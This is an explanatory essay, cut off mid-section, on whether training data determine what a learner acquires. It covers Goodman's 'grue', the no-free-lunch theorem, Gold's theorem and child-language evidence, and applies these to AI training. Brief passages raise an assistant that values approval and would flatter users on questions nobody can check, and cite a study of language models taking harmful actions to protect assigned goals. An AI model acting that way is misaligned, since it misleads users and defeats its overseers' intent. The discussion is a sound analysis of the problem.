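# Whether training data determines the values and behaviour a learned system acquires

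## What it means for data to leave the learned result open

Learning from examples means using a limited number of observed cases to infer a rule that also covers unobserved ones. A child hears a limited set of sentences and later produces sentences that no one in the household ever spoke. A company trains a chatbot on text and on ratings of its answers, then releases it to people who ask things no rater thought of. In both cases, the examples fit more than one rule, and the rules disagree about cases outside the examples. This is called underdetermination. It raises the question of how far training data determine what a learned system will do and value, and how far this depends on what the learner brought with it.

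Philosophers have long asked this question, and it became an empirical dispute in linguistics in the second half of the twentieth century. It has mattered more in practice since companies began using examples and ratings to teach AI systems manners and values. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about how much they can rely on training data to achieve this.

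### Eight bowls of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will taste good from its temperature, colour and smell. Three binary digits describe each bowl. The first is 1 for hot and 0 for cold, the second is 1 for bright and 0 for dull, and the third is 1 for reeking and 0 for not. This makes eight possible bowls, from 000 to 111. A rule assigns yes (tasty) or no to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

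Suppose the learner has tasted every bowl except 110 and 111, and all six were bad. Four of the 256 rules are consistent with those results.

| Rule | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | no | no |
| Only hot, bright bowls that reek are tasty | no | yes |
| Only hot, bright bowls that do not reek are tasty | yes | no |
| All hot, bright bowls are tasty, and no others | yes | yes |

All four agree with everything the learner has tasted, and any two of them disagree about at least one of the remaining bowls.

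The learner's hypothesis space is the set of rules it can represent or consider. A learner that can represent all 256 rules still has four candidates after the six tastings. A learner limited to rules that consult at most one feature has only eight rules to begin with: always yes, always no, and two for each feature. Of these, only "always no" fits the six tastings, because each feature took both values among the six bad bowls. The narrower learner's answer therefore comes from both the data and the limit on its hypothesis space. If in truth all hot, bright bowls are tasty, this learner could taste all eight bowls and still be unable to state the rule, which depends on two features.

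Inductive bias is the broader term for whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. It can be a hard limit on the hypothesis space, a preference for short rules, or a procedure that copies the label of the most similar training example.

Both missing bowls are hot and bright, a combination that never occurred among the six. Cases that differ systematically from the training examples are called out of distribution. If the kitchen serves all eight kinds and the learner hasn't met two of them yet, more breakfasts will settle which rule is right. But if the kitchen never serves hot, bright oatmeal, a thousand more breakfasts will repeat the same six facts and leave the same four rules. A rule is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Here the rule is identifiable from the first kitchen's breakfasts but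 not from the second's.

### The trouble with choosing the simplest rule

Most people who look at the table will want to pick its top line. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in 1739, and again in 1748, what reasoning could lead from observed cases to conclusions about unobserved ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove this assumption, since a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, since every argument from experience already relies on it. Hume did not think people should stop drawing such inferences. He thought custom, a kind of natural instinct, produces them, which in present terms makes custom an inductive bias.

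The American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem in 1955. Even if nature is regular, there are many regularities to choose from. Goodman illustrated this with a made-up colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colours for any emerald first examined after *t*.

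The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why "grue" can't be dismissed as contrived just because its definition mentions a date. The companion word "bleen" applies to things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. "Green" and "blue" can be defined in terms of "grue" and "bleen" just as well as the reverse, and a speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define "green".

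The same trick works on the oatmeal if "drab" means bad-tasting for any bowl that is not both hot and bright, and good-tasting for any bowl that is. All six bowls were drab. "Every bowl is drab" is as short as "every bowl is bad", but it predicts that 110 and 111 will taste good. So the advice to choose the simplest rule is no help until someone has chosen a language for writing the rules, and that choice is already a choice of inductive bias. Goodman's own answer was that people project "green" because they have used it in so many earlier predictions, which makes it better "entrenched". Like Hume's appeal to custom, this describes what people do but does not prove them right.

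Computer scientists' formal measure of simplicity also depends on the language used. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, define the Kolmogorov complexity of some data as the length of the shortest program that outputs them in a fixed programming language. Switching to another general-purpose language changes these lengths by at most a constant number of bits. That constant hardly matters for a large body of data, but it can reverse any simplicity ranking of rules that take eight bits to write down.

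### A learner without bias

Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner with no bias could never go beyond its examples. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. A learner without bias can represent every rule, and it discards a rule only when an example contradicts it. Mitchell called the remaining rules the version space.

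For any input the learner has not seen, each remaining rule that gives yes is paired with another that gives no and agrees with it everywhere else. The examples cannot eliminate just one of the pair, because the two rules differ only on that unseen input. A vote among the remaining rules on that input therefore always ends in a tie. In the oatmeal table, two rules make 110 tasty and two do not, and the same holds for 111. The unbiased learner can repeat its six labels but has no basis for predicting the other two bowls.

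Mitchell also proposed grounds for choosing a bias, including factual knowledge of the domain, knowledge of where the examples came from, and a preference for simplicity. Waters and Honenberger (2024) list these grounds in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, a review of the different senses of "bias", and caution that a learner's need for some bias does not justify any particular one. The version space always contains a rule that gets every new case wrong, and a learner whose bias selects that rule may well do worse than one that declines to predict.

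### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert turned this limit into a theorem about averages. A simple version of his no-free-lunch theorem applies to any learner, meaning any procedure that receives labelled examples and returns a rule. The learner sees a fixed set of inputs that leaves out at least one. If its accuracy on the unseen inputs is averaged over all possible true rules, with each rule counted once, the result is exactly 50% for every learner.

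We can check the three-bit case by hand. Suppose the learner tastes the six bad bowls and concludes that no bowl is tasty. If that is true, its accuracy on the two unseen bowls is 1. If either of the middle rules in the table is true, its accuracy is ½, and if all hot, bright bowls are tasty, it is 0. The average is (1 + ½ + ½ + 0) / 4 = ½. If the learner had chosen any of the other three rules, it would have got the same four scores in a different order. The six tastings could have gone 2⁶ = 64 ways, and each way leaves four possible rules and the same four scores, so the average over all 64 × 4 = 256 rules is also ½.

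Wolpert shows that this applies even to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some examples and choosing the method that predicts them best. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the method that predicts them worst. Over all rules, each beats the other equally often. Some years earlier, in *Limitations on Inductive Learning* (1989), Thomas Dietterich had tested three real learning programs, including a neural network, on this kind of problem, using rules over three binary features. All three did very poorly. He then used a counting argument to derive an upper bound on how many rules a learner can reliably acquire.

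The theorem assumes that a learner is scored only on inputs absent from its training data, that each answer is simply right or wrong, and that all rules count equally. The second assumption matters because, as Wolpert (1995) noted, some learners do beat others on average under other measures, such as squared error. But the third matters most. Counting all rules equally means supposing that the label of every unseen input is a fresh coin flip, whatever the labels of the seen inputs were. Rao and colleagues (1995), cited by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, called this the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), call the assumption absurd for any real situation.

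Wolpert answered that anyone who thinks the world favours their method must argue for it, since as many ways of weighting the rules favour a rival method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weighting needs a defence just as much, and that Wolpert never gave one. Their reply seems right. They keep a weaker claim that uses no weighting: every procedure that works from data alone does badly on some task that another procedure does well on.

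Real tasks, at any rate, look very little like coin flips. Goldblum and colleagues show this with compression. Data that follow a pattern have a short description, and almost no random data do; the chance of shortening a random string by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. The researchers trained networks on standard collections of photographs and on tables of ordinary records, then used each trained network to encode the labels. On most of the tables and on the photographs the labels shrank far below the size that random labels would need, even with the space for the network itself included. (Networks also lean towards simple patterns of their own accord, which is one proposed reason why they generalise at all.)

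So the theorem is a poor reason to despair of learning in general, but that doesn't mean the structure of the world will settle a given case. A learner that expects simple patterns can throw out a vast number of wild rules, but "no bowl is tasty" and "all hot, bright bowls are tasty" are both simple, and the regularity of photographs doesn't show which of them holds in this kitchen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that many standard methods need both data and a model, by which they mean a hypothesis space that the user chooses. Theory can then show that a method does as well as possible relative to that choice, but the user still has to make it.

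### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the network produces an output for each example. A formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the network fits its examples. Language models go through this in stages, with different material. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. The result can serve as a base model, the starting point for a later stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Developers can also train with reward. A reward function scores the model's outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to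 make high-scoring outputs more likely. Since nobody has a formula for a good answer, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer. The rule by which the trained model chooses its outputs is called its policy.

No one writes the intended rule into the network at any of these stages. People supply examples or scores, and gradient descent finds weights that fit them. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most current alignment techniques likewise shape the training data, and so affect behaviour indirectly, through whatever internal structures the data produce.

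### Three different claims

"The data do not determine the result" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Saying that data leave the learned result open can mean that data never logically compel one rule. The oatmeal table proves this for its own case. The same proof works whenever there are cases outside the examples, because someone can always write down a second rule that fits the examples and differs elsewhere. The claim is therefore true of every learner that goes beyond its data, including those that get everything right, so it is not by itself a reason to expect trouble from a particular system.

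Whether learners given the same data actually diverge is an empirical question, since they may agree even when the data allow other results. Everyone seems to project "green" although "grue" fits the same evidence, and children who hear different samples of a language end up with much the same grammar, which Noam Chomsky used to argue that part of grammar must be innate. Testing for divergence requires training several learners on identical examples, varying something else, such as the random starting weights or the base model, and comparing them on cases unlike the examples. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer evidence of this sort in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They used a psychological model of polite speech, which represents how a speaker trades off competing aims, to track open language models through training on feedback. The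 choice of base model and pretraining data had persistent effects compared with the choice of feedback data or alignment method, which suggests that two base models given the same feedback can end up with different priorities. If such experiments kept finding agreement, that would count against divergence, but it would show only that the learners shared a bias, not that their answer was correct.

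A separate claim is that even unlimited data of the same kind could not decide between the rival rules. This is a claim about identifiability, and it requires a proof that the rules produce exactly the same data of that kind, as they do in the kitchen that never serves hot, bright oatmeal. A case within that kind of data where the rules give different results would refute it. The claim can be true even when all learners agree, because learners with the same bias can converge on an answer that no amount of their data could settle. Where it is true, collecting more of the same data will not help, and someone has to find a different kind of data or change the learner's bias.

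### Behaviour and values

The behaviour of a person or an AI system consists of the answers they give and the actions they take. Their values explain their choices across situations, for instance which of two good things they put first when the two conflict.

An assistant that told people the truth throughout its training may value truth, or it may value approval and have had raters who checked the facts and marked down every falsehood. Both explanations predict the same answers as long as someone can check them, but different answers when a user hopes for flattery on a question nobody can check. If training included no such questions, even a complete record of what the assistant did would not show which explanation was right, because attributing a value to it means predicting what it would do in situations that have not come up. Choices also depend on beliefs, so even more combinations of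 values and beliefs fit the same record.

To study values, researchers place a system in situations where values conflict and look for a consistent order of priority. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews a group of these studies. Language models do show structured priorities, but these depend on how they are elicited and shift, for example, when an evaluation moves from multiple choice to open-ended replies. A supposed value that changes with the format of the question explains less about a system's behaviour than we would expect a value to explain.

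Transfer to situations outside the training is better evidence. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that the choices of six language models shifted by 14 to 23 points on test items from levels that the training had not covered. The shifts stayed about the same size after the researchers removed the test situations that most resembled the training ones, so copied wording is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to establish whether "belief" is the right word for what changed, because a model disposed to pick certain replies in a range of new situations could still behave differently, in some untested situation, from a model that held the belief.

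## 1957 to 1987: the argument that grammar must be partly innate

A child learning a first language faces the oatmeal problem on a larger scale, because many grammars fit the sentences the child has heard. The American linguist Noam Chomsky argued from this that grammar must be partly innate.

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky treated a grammar as a set of formal rules that generates all and only the sentences of a language. Such a grammar always goes beyond the sentences a linguist has collected, and Chomsky doubted that any mechanical procedure could derive it from them. He set linguistic theory a more modest goal, which was to provide a way to decide which of two proposed grammars is better given the same sentences. He presented this as a problem for linguists, but by *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) he was treating it as a problem for children too. He argued that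 children must start with a specification of what a human grammar can look like (a hypothesis space) and a method for choosing among the possible grammars that fit what they hear (an inductive bias). He held that both are innate, and called the innate part universal grammar. In *Rules and Representations* (1980), he gave the argument its current name, "the poverty of the stimulus", because it claims that the speech children hear is too limited to explain the grammar they end up with.

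### The argument step by step

Versions of the argument differ, but most of them come down to something like this:

1. Adult speakers agree about which sentences are grammatical, including kinds of sentence they rarely or never heard as children.
2. The sentences children hear fit the adult rules, but they also fit rival rules that give different verdicts on the unheard sentences.
3. Adults do not reliably correct children who follow a rival rule.
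4. Children arrive at the adult rules all the same.
5. So children have some bias that favours the adult rules.
6. No general-purpose bias, such as a preference for short rules or frequent patterns, would favour the adult rules over their rivals.
7. So the bias is specific to language.
8. Children could not have learned this bias from experience, so it is innate.

Almost nobody disputes that children have some bias. Mitchell's argument already implies it, since a learner without bias could only repeat what it had heard. People who think children learn grammar with the same abilities they use to learn that dogs like meat also believe in a bias, but a general one. The controversial claim is that the bias is specific to language. This depends on the claim that no general bias would be enough, which covers every general learner anyone could devise. Showing that one proposed learner fails does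 not rule out the others.

The last step also needs separate support. A child might work out from easy sentences that English words group into phrases, and then expect later rules to refer to phrases. This expectation would be a bias about language, but the child would have learned it.

### Two rules for asking a question

Chomsky's standard example was the English yes/no question. *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, by the linguists Crain and Nakayama (1987), adapts a version he published in 1971. English speakers turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" and "I can go" into "Can I go?" A child who hears such pairs might conclude that a question moves the first auxiliary (a verb such as "is" or "can") to the front, or that it moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Crain and Nakayama add a third possible rule, moving the last auxiliary. The table applies the three rules to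 longer statements, with an asterisk on each result that English speakers reject.

| Statement | First auxiliary | Last auxiliary | Main-clause auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is tall. | Is the man tall? | Is the man tall? | Is the man tall? |
| The dog is chasing the cat that is running. | Is the dog chasing the cat that is running? | *Is the dog is chasing the cat that running? | Is the dog chasing the cat that is running? |
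| The man who is tall is in the other room. | *Is the man who tall is in the other room? | Is the man who is tall in the other room? | Is the man who is tall in the other room? |

Only the main-clause rule gets every line right. The sentence about the dog is long and has two auxiliaries, but it can't distinguish the first-auxiliary rule from the correct one, because its first auxiliary is also the main one. A sentence can distinguish them only if another auxiliary comes before the main one, as when the subject contains a clause such as "who is tall". The child also has to hear the question form, because both rules are only about forming questions. The statement about the man in the other room therefore fits both.

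The first-auxiliary rule treats the sentence as a string of words and scans it from the left, so linguists call it linear. The main-clause rule is called structure-dependent because it refers to units such as "subject" and "main clause". To use it, a speaker must know that "the man who is tall" is a single unit. Crain and Nakayama observe that the linear rule seems computationally simpler and that children presumably encounter simple questions first. A child with a general preference for simple rules should therefore choose the linear rule, which is wrong. The example thus seemed to support the claim that no general-purpose bias would be enough to learn the correct rule.

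But as with "grue", what counts as simple depends on the language for writing the rules. "First auxiliary" is short for a learner that stores sentences as strings of words. A learner that already stores them as phrases would have to take a phrase apart to find the first auxiliary, but can use the short rule "swap the subject with the auxiliary after it". Which rule is simpler for children therefore depends on how they represent sentences. Crain and Nakayama describe a 1982 experiment in which Charles Read and Peter Schreiber had seven- and eight-year-olds play a game of repeating a fragment of each sentence they heard. When the fragment was a whole phrase, such as the subject, more than half of the children learned to do it correctly four times running. None did when it was a sequence of four words or syllables that cut across phrases. Children of that age find phrases easier to work with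 than arbitrary strings, though they may have learned this from seven years of listening to English.

English contains questions that show which rule is correct, so the rule can be identified from the language as a whole. Chomsky claimed that people rarely hear these questions, and that a person might go through much of life without hearing one. He offered no count, and later researchers checked his claim against recordings of speech to children.

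### Four kinds of evidence

Questions like "Is the man who is tall in the other room?" are direct positive evidence, meaning sentences that fit the correct rule but not its rival. A child might also get indirect positive evidence from other kinds of sentences. For example, hearing that "he" can replace "the man who is tall" suggests that English treats those words as a unit, and a learner who expects a language to be consistent could apply this to questions.

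Negative evidence is information about what is not in the language. A child gets it directly when someone says that a sentence is wrong, and indirectly by noticing that a sentence never turns up although a rule makes it possible. For example, a child who follows the first-auxiliary rule could notice that nobody says "Is the man who tall is in the other room?" The absence of this sentence is informative only if there were enough occasions for such a question, and Chomsky claimed that these occasions are rare.

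The argument relies heavily on the claim that children get little usable correction. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied recordings of parents and children and found that parents' approval was tied much more closely to the truth of what a child said than to its grammar. Crain and Nakayama, citing 1966 work by David McNeill, add that children mostly ignore the corrections they do get. In McNeill's best-known example, a child kept saying "Nobody don't like me" while the mother repeated "Nobody likes me", until the child finally said "Nobody don't likes me".

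Without correction, a child may not discover that their rules allow ungrammatical sentences. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, describes a child who has learned a language that contains all of English plus sentences like "Kicked Mary the boy". Every English sentence is grammatical in this larger language, so none will contradict the child's rules. Crain and Nakayama apply the same reasoning to questions. A child who has adopted the first-auxiliary rule and then hears "Is the man who is tall in the other room?" may add the correct rule and keep the old one, as if English had two ways of forming questions. Hearing such sentences rules out the old rule only if the child also assumes that English has a single rule for forming questions. The linguist Kenneth Wexler had proposed a principle of this kind, under which a child keeps two competing rules only if they hear evidence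 for each. Crain and Nakayama report Steven Pinker's comment that there is no straightforward way to apply this principle to rules of syntax.

On Chomsky's account, the difficulty never arises, because children don't consider linear rules and so have nothing to unlearn. But children do unlearn other mistakes. Crain and Nakayama cite research on errors like "Who deaded my kitty cat?", which start at around three and last until at least seven. Adults don't talk like this, so children must have some way, even if it is slow, to drop rules that permit ungrammatical sentences.

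### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) contains the best-known mathematical result about learning from positive evidence. Its abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, starts from a class of possible languages and a method of presenting information about an unknown one. Gold compared two such methods: a "text", which gives the learner only sentences that belong to the language, and an "informant", which gives it strings of words labelled as belonging or not.

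Gold treats a language as a set of sentences. A text presents the learner with an endless sequence of sentences from the language, one at a time. They can come in any order and repeat, but every sentence of the language must appear at least once. After each sentence, the learner names a language. It succeeds if it eventually names the right language and never changes its answer after that. To learn a class of languages, it must succeed on every language in the class, whatever order the sentences come in.

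The theorem is that no learner can learn, from texts, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language.

To see why, we can take the infinite language that consists of "It is cold", "It is very cold", "It is very, very cold" and so on. The class also contains the language with only the first of these sentences, the language with only the first two, and so on for every number. We can repeat "It is cold" to any learner until it names the one-sentence language, then mix in "It is very cold" and repeat both until it names the two-sentence language. We can continue in the same way, adding the next sentence each time the learner names the current language.

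Every learner fails on at least one language in the class. If the learner gets stuck at some stage, say with five sentences, it keeps hearing only those five without ever naming the language they make up, so it fails on that finite language. If it never gets stuck, it eventually hears every sentence of the infinite language, which makes the sequence a legitimate text for that language. But it also changes its answer infinitely often, so it fails on the infinite language because it never settles on an answer.

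A learner can succeed on part of the class. If it always guesses that the language is just the set of sentences heard so far, it will learn every finite language but never the infinite one. If it jumps to the infinite language after three sentences, it will learn that one but miss many of the finite ones. The theorem covers every learner, including those that prefer simple hypotheses or treat the absence of a sentence as evidence against it. Changing the order in which a learner prefers its hypotheses only changes which languages it fails on, so guaranteeing success requires removing languages from the hypothesis space. Johnson points out that several critics missed the theorem's generality. They took Gold to be describing an unbiased learner, or one with unlimited memory, and replied that real children have preferences and strategies.

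Many people took this as mathematical support for Chomsky. They argued that because children do learn their languages, their hypothesis space must be restricted, and the restriction must be innate. Johnson's main objection is that this argument uses "learn" in two different senses. In Gold's sense, a learner has to cope with every order of presentation, including the one designed in the proof to fool that particular learner. Children do not face such an order, because parents do not wait for a child to settle on a wrong theory of English before using the next kind of sentence. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that has never mattered in the ordinary use of calculators.

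Gold also requires the learner to identify exactly the right language, while a child only has to end up close enough to the people around them. How much this matters depends on how closeness is measured. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* replaces exact success with approximate success and gives a 2021 proof that a class like Gold's is learnable under one simple measure of distance between languages. The paper adds that measures of this type, which work by counting, have no relevance to how people acquire language. Allowing approximate success therefore does not automatically overcome Gold's result.

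In another respect, Gold asks for less than children achieve. His learner may take any finite amount of time, whereas children finish within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by an estimate Johnson cites. So children could be unable to learn a class that is learnable in Gold's sense, and the reverse is also possible. Johnson concludes that little of psychological interest follows from the theorem. This seems right about the argument from Gold to innate grammar, since the theorem does not establish where a restriction comes from or whether it is specific to language.

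A complete text contains every sentence of the language and no others, so it determines the language. The theorem therefore doesn't show that even unlimited data would leave the language undetermined. At any given moment, though, the learner has heard only a finite part of the text, and it can't tell whether a longer sentence is still to come.

### Crain and Nakayama's experiment

Crain and Nakayama tested whether children ever try the linear rule in a study of thirty children aged three to five. They chose this age because children that young still often apply rules too widely, so a child who had adopted the linear rule should still be using it.

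The experimenters had the children ask questions to a doll of Jabba the Hutt, from *Star Wars*. A typical prompt was "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The prompt has the words in statement order, so the child has to form the question. The main-clause rule gives "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy?", while the linear rule gives "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

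The children made many errors, but not that one. A common error was an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Sometimes a child started again halfway through, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" The prompts also included sentences like the one about the dog and the cat, which let Crain and Nakayama rule out the last-auxiliary rule. They concluded that children "unerringly hypothesize structure-dependent rules", as Chomsky had claimed.

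This is good evidence that children of this age do not form questions by moving the first auxiliary, but weaker evidence about what they do instead. A child who produces the extra "is" might be copying the main-clause auxiliary to the front and forgetting to delete the original, which would be structure-dependent. But a child who copied the first auxiliary and forgot to delete it would produce the same words. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs sentences with two different auxiliaries, such as "The boy who can run is happy", where copying the first one would give "Can the boy who can run is happy?" Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment to explore the errors, and it did not change their conclusion.

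The children may also have avoided the predicted error for reasons unrelated to any rule for questions. The prompt contains the phrase "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse", and repeating it whole is easier than removing a word from the middle. English speakers also hardly ever say "who watching", so a child who has learned which words tend to follow which might avoid it. Later researchers built statistical models based on this second explanation.

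Pinker suggested to Crain and Nakayama that children may follow a rule based on meaning rather than structure. Under this rule, they avoid moving words out of clauses such as "who is tall", which usually contain information the listener already has. The rule gives the same results as the main-clause rule on every sentence in the paper, and Crain and Nakayama acknowledge that their data can't exclude it. They propose testing it with "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball", which doesn't presuppose any particular boys. They expected children to turn this sentence into a question correctly too, but hadn't tested it. In their third experiment, they tested a different account based on meaning, in which children first build their grammatical categories from what words refer to. They found that the meaning of the subject didn't affect the rule children used.

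The biggest weakness in the argument is that children could have a structure-dependent rule without having been born with it. A three-year-old has heard an enormous amount of English, and the experimenters had no record of what these thirty children had heard. The results are consistent with an innate ban on linear rules, but also with children having learned from ordinary statements that English works in phrases, or having a general tendency to group things into units, in language or anywhere else. Telling these explanations apart would require giving the same input to learners with different biases, which nobody can do with children.

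It is unclear how much an innate ban would help. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, reviewed proposals about innate grammar in five areas, including structure dependence, and argued that innate knowledge does not solve the learning problem in any of them. Their argument is plausible for questions, because a child born knowing that rules refer to subjects and main clauses would still have to learn, from the same speech as other children, which English words are auxiliaries and where the subject ends. A child who can work that out has already learned most of what the main-clause rule requires.

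## 1990 to 2017: statistical learning as a reply, in grammar and in morals

For more than twenty years, linguists repeated Chomsky's claim that people hardly ever hear the questions that would show a child which auxiliary to move, but few of them counted how often such questions occurred. When critics searched texts and recordings, they found some, and researchers disagreed about whether there were enough. Others argued that children might not need them, because ordinary sentences contain statistical patterns that point to the same rule. Philosophers and psychologists later had much the same argument about how children learn moral rules.

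### How often children hear the deciding questions

A question can show whether English follows the first-auxiliary rule or the main-clause rule only if the two rules give different results. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, found such questions in every collection of English they searched. In a *Wall Street Journal* archive containing about 23,000 questions, the first was the 15th question. The 180th was "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?", where the first-auxiliary rule would give "Am what I doing is in the shareholders' best interest?" They also counted questions that begin with words like "where", because these move an auxiliary too. For example, an adult had asked a two-year-old named Nina "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", where the first-auxiliary rule would move "was" instead of "is".

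Because the *Wall Street Journal* differs from the speech toddlers hear, Pullum and Scholz also estimated how many deciding questions a child hears at home. They used a 1995 study of 42 children by Betty Hart and Todd Risley. By age three, a child in a family on welfare, the group that talked least, has heard about 10 million words. At four words per utterance, this makes 2.5 million utterances, of which about 30%, or 750,000, are questions. Pullum and Scholz estimated that at least 1% of these were deciding questions, which gives at least 7,500. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the child would have heard 750.

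Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied in the same issue of the journal that 1% is far too high. Pullum and Scholz had taken their examples from a single recording of Nina, which contains more deciding questions than any of her other 55 recordings. Legate and Yang went through all 56 and added the recordings of a boy called Adam. Both sets come from CHILDES, a public archive of conversations between children and adults.

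| Adult speech | To Nina | To Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Deciding yes/no questions | 0 | 0 |
| Deciding questions with "where", "what" and so on | 14 | 4 |
| Deciding questions as a share of all questions | 0.068% | 0.045% |
| Deciding questions as a share of all sentences | 0.030% | 0.020% |

None of the nearly 67,000 sentences was a question of Chomsky's own type, which begins with "is" or another auxiliary and has a second auxiliary inside the subject.

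To judge whether 14 is enough, Legate and Yang looked for something else that children learn at about the same age. Young English speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence until they are about three. Linguists think they learn to stop by hearing sentences like "There's a man at the door", where "there" fills the subject position without referring to anything. In a sample of 11,214 adult sentences, 140 (about 1.2%) were of this kind. The youngest children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment were also just over three. Legate and Yang reasoned that if children learn the rule for questions from examples too, the deciding examples should be about as common, but in Nina's recordings they are forty times rarer.

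They had some support for using frequency in this way. At around three, German and Dutch children learn where their languages put the verb, and the sentences that reveal it also make up about 1.2% of what they hear. French children learn a different rule about verbs by eighteen months, and the sentences that reveal it make up about 7% of what they hear.

But the two sides' figures were closer than they sound. If we apply Legate and Yang's rates to the 750,000 questions in Pullum and Scholz's estimate, a child hears roughly 340 to 510 deciding questions by the age of three, not far below the cautious figure of 750. Sampson (2002), in *Exploring the richness of the stimulus*, also concluded from four million words of everyday conversation that Chomsky and others had been wrong about what people say. Neither side had a theory of how many examples are enough. Legate and Yang's comparison assumes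 that a sentence with "there" and a deciding question are about equally useful to a learner, but they may not be, because an example's usefulness depends on which rules it has to distinguish.

Legate and Yang also pointed out that the first-auxiliary rule is only one of endlessly many wrong rules that fit simple questions. Another is a rule that moves whichever auxiliary stands at a prime-numbered place in the sentence. This purely logical underdetermination is a weak argument for innate grammar, because any learner with a mild preference for simple rules would ignore prime numbers.

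Pullum and Scholz raised a better puzzle about Chomsky's claim that people can live their whole lives without producing a sentence that shows which rule they follow. If he is right, some adults may have learned the wrong rule without anyone noticing. The rarer these sentences are, the weaker the evidence that all learners learn the same rule.

### When absence counts as evidence

Pullum and Scholz argue that people can learn what doesn't happen from many cases in which it didn't. Children learn that bedrooms don't contain cookers, for example, though nobody tells them so, and Pullum and Scholz add that it would be odd to explain this by innate knowledge of furniture. In the same way, a child might discard a grammatical rule that allows too much.

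Statisticians can calculate how strong such evidence is. Suppose rule A allows 10 types of sentence and rule B allows 100, including all 10 of A's. A child hears five sentences that fit both rules. If speakers follow rule A and pick sentence types at random, the probability of those five is (1/10)⁵, or one in 100,000. If they follow rule B, it is (1/100)⁵, or one in ten billion. The five sentences therefore favour A by 100,000 to 1. Under the size principle, examples that fit two rules favour the one that allows less, and each example multiplies the advantage, in this case by 100/10 = 10.

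The learner's initial preferences still affect its conclusion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the learner's initial odds by the odds from the evidence. A learner that began by thinking B a thousand times more probable than A would end up thinking A a hundred times more probable than B.

This suggests how the child in Johnson's example could abandon a language that contains English plus sentences like "Kicked Mary the boy". Each day without such a sentence makes the larger language less probable, though it remains logically possible. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, complain that arguments from the lack of correction typically ignore this kind of probabilistic learning.

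There is evidence that people reason like this. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum taught children and adults made-up words by showing them objects. After seeing one Dalmatian, people were fairly willing to apply the new word to other dogs, but after seeing three, they mostly restricted it to Dalmatians. Three Dalmatians are as consistent with "dog" as one is, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence for all three to have spots.

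The weak point is the assumption that examples are drawn at random from everything the true rule allows. Adults speak to toddlers in short, simple sentences, and would do so whatever the grammar of their language. If they would have said the same five sentences under either rule, those sentences favour neither. Likewise, if the kitchen never serves hot, bright oatmeal, a customer can't infer from its absence how it tastes.

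The objection has less force against deciding questions that adults actually ask, because in each one the speaker could have used the other rule. Imagine a child choosing between a grammar that has only the main-clause rule and one that also has the first-auxiliary rule, with speakers using each half the time. Every deciding question that follows the main-clause rule is twice as probable under the first grammar, so the 14 in Nina's recordings would favour that grammar by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000 to 1. Fourteen examples could therefore be enough for a learner who had narrowed the choice to these two grammars and weighed the evidence perfectly, though a two-year-old may not be such a learner.

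### The model that counted word pairs

Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen tried to show that children could learn without hearing any deciding questions. They built on a 1996 finding by Jenny Saffran and colleagues that eight-month-old babies notice which syllables tend to follow which in a stream of made-up speech. They reasoned that older children might do the same with words.

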